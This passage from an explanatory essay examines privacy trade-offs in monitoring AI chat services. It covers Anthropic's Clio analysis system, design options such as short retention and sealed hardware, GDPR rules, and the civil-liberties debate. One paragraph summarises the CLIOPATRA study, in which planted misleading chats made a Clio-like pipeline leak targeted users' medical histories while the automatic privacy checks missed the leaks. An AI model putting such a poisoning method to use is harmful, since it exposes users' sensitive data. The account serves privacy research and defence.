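Researchers see each group's description and size. They might learn that many people want help with a divorce, but not who those people are. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a provider can afford to analyse a large share of its traffic.

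### How well Clio protects people

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, each on one of 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The team suspects that these test chats were worse because the models that wrote them tend to avoid such subjects.

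To test privacy, the team followed 5,000 real conversations through the process. About 10% of the original chats contained private information, meaning details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the first step, 1.5% of the summaries did. The team found none in the group descriptions. But a language model made these judgements. It was right on 98% of a separate test set, though it could miss the same details as the models that wrote the descriptions.

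According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company later asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to try to identify people from results it was about to publish. The researchers spent two weeks trying and identified no one, though they linked one description to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

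In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and added misleading chats designed to make it reveal someone else's information. When the attacker already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, all of which were artificial. Automatic privacy checks failed to detect major leaks.

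Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult, because an outsider doesn't know when a study will take place or which chats it will include. This is a strong point, since if a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the victim's chat is absent 99.9% of the time, however many misleading chats the attacker adds. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's details in advance. The Imperial College audit doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic's rules for it assumed an attacker who works only from published results.

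Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a formal guarantee. One kind, differential privacy, limits how much any single person's data can affect a published result:

P(result with her chat) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including a user's chat can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals very little about that user. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to descriptions written in ordinary language.

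### When a group leads back to accounts

For safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections by keeping small groups and skipping the final check that removes identifying descriptions. It can also link the results to individual accounts, which only a small number of authorised staff may see.

A rule that hides groups of six people from a researcher would also hide the man posing as a widowed engineer, because he has six accounts.

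In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Authorised staff then examined the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and banned the accounts. Clio also helped expose accounts that resold access to Claude. At the time of the 2024 paper, Anthropic took no automatic action based on a group alone, which matters because about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

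In safety work, Clio helps staff choose which conversations to read. This can still protect privacy, because staff who start with a suspicious group of conversations open fewer innocent ones than staff who search at random. But Anthropic's promise in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations covers only the research use.

If a research study finds a group of users who are breaking the rules, Anthropic gives the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). Those results show the team that the problem exists but don't identify the users responsible.

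### Designs that reduce the cost

Providers can reduce what they store, what their staff can see, or both. Each choice also makes some misuse harder to find.

| Design | What it protects | What detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Older text, against leaks, court orders and changes of policy | Slow patterns; evidence for investigations and appeals |
| Scoring without storing | Nearly all text, against staff and later demands | Checking whether a score was right; searching old chats for a newly discovered scam |
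| Aggregate analysis | Individuals, against the people who study usage | Single offenders, small networks and rare but serious misuse |
| Sealed hardware | Text, against the provider itself and anyone who obtains its records | Human review, most investigations and police referrals based on the text |

If a provider cuts retention from 30 days to three and use stays steady, it holds a tenth as much text, and a thief or a court can get only a tenth as much. But if a scammer writes to one new woman a day, investigators see letters to only three women instead of 30.

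Sealed hardware protects privacy the most. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which the company cannot read a user's conversation with its AI. In a typical system of this kind, a special processor keeps its memory encrypted, even from the company that runs the computer. Before sending anything, the user's app requires a signed statement identifying the program the processor is running, and checks that program against a published version. The app then encrypts the message so that only that program can read it.

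Users still have to trust the maker of the processor, and someone has to inspect the published program. But if the design works, the provider has no readable text to leak or hand over.

Christakis welcomes the WhatsApp mode but points out that a provider that can't see a conversation can't intervene to prevent harm. This is true of human intervention, but a classifier could still run inside the sealed hardware and stop a reply, or alert the provider that an account had passed a threshold for fraud. However, an update could make the same program report political opinions, so users would need a way to notice such a change.

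Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with no use of conversations for training or advertising, strict limits on retention, and as little human review as possible. Scammers would want to use it too, but a provider could make it less useful to them by limiting the number of messages and leaving out agents and other tools. A scammer writing to thirty women would soon reach a message limit that someone grieving for their father would hardly notice. These restrictions wouldn't prevent misuse that takes only one message, such as a threat against a school.

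For ordinary chats, it is probably most sensible to score everything as it passes, delete unflagged text quickly, and keep flagged text longer under strict access rules. Providers could also tell users afterwards when an employee has read their chat, unless this would harm an investigation. Christakis recommends such notices where feasible, or a log that users can check. The notices would work partly because they would be awkward for the company.

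### What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to monitoring because prompts, account details and classifier scores are data about identifiable people. It allows a provider to look for misuse if the provider meets several conditions.

| Requirement | What it means for misuse monitoring |
|---|---|
| A legal basis | Usually a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, that users' own interests do not outweigh |
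| Specific purposes | The provider can't simply reuse an abuse log for advertising |
| No more data than necessary | The provider needs a reason to store text if a score would be enough |
| Limited storage | The provider must delete data it no longer needs for the purpose |
| Information | Users must be able to learn the purposes, the kinds of recipient and how long storage lasts |
| Risk assessment | The provider must assess high-risk monitoring before it starts |
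| Access and objection | Users can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, object to its use |

The legal basis depends on weighing the interests in monitoring against users' privacy. The provider has a strong interest in stopping the romance scam, and the women the scammer writes to have an even stronger one. But the provider must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. If a classifier can clear 99.9% of chats, it is hard to justify having employees read a random tenth of them. Users' reasonable expectations count too, which is a problem if an app feels like a confidant and the provider mentions human review only in its policy. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, as saying that warning users not to share sensitive information doesn't fully solve the problem while the product keeps inviting them to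 share it.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. It forbids the use of such data unless a listed exception applies, and no exception was written for monitoring chatbots. A provider can't know in advance which chats contain such data, so this is probably the least settled part of the law for general monitoring.

The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account that a person needs for work might qualify, though losing a free one may not. Where the regulation allows such a decision, the user can usually demand that a person review it. A banned user can also request their data, which may reveal a reason the provider left out of its letter, but the provider can withhold some details to protect other people.

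A deployer normally decides how to use its customers' data, and the provider follows the deployer's instructions. A provider that checks those customers' chats to enforce its own policies is arguably acting for its own purposes, and would then need its own legal basis.

Truly anonymous results fall outside the GDPR. The Board's draft guidelines set three tests for anonymity, which Anthropic has adopted for the research results it shares. Under these tests, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. Results that lead investigators back to accounts fail the first test by design, so the GDPR still applies to Clio's safety work. It also applies to reading the original chats to produce the anonymous results.

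### The civil-liberties case and the public-safety case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, compares chat logs to a handwritten diary. It argues that people need privacy to ask how to protect themselves at a protest or escape an abusive relationship, and that police must therefore "get a warrant" for a particular person's chats. It wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over data, and publish how many demands they receive. EFF also expects that police and private litigants will eventually ask for user data if a company stores a lot of it.

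Geist adds that lower thresholds for telling the police would encourage companies to watch their users more closely.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers put public safety first and wanted OpenAI to explain why it had not called the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, complained that the company had offered no "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when companies must contact the police.

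The two sides disagree less about principles than this suggests. A warrant requirement limits when the police can demand data, while the ministers were asking when a company should volunteer it. Someone could consistently support strict warrant requirements and also want OpenAI to report a credible plan to attack a school.

They differ more on facts, such as how many people avoid asking for help because they fear monitoring. If one user in a thousand does, that is hundreds of thousands of people on a large service, some of whom may be in danger themselves. The interviews make it plausible that some people hold back, but they can't measure how many do.

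Another question is whether data kept for safety stays with the safety team. The New York Times case supports EFF's prediction, since the court's interest in copyright was unrelated to why people wrote the chats or why OpenAI stored them. Supporters of monitoring could answer that most of those chats would have existed without any abuse checks, so ending the checks would not have protected them.

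They also disagree about how much serious misuse a provider would miss if it kept less text. A provider could check this by taking its confirmed cases of fraud, hacking and violence from last year and counting how many its staff would still have caught with seven days of text instead of 30. If they would have caught 98%, keeping everyone's chats for the other 23 days would be hard to defend, but if they would have caught 60%, EFF would have to argue that privacy is worth the missed cases.
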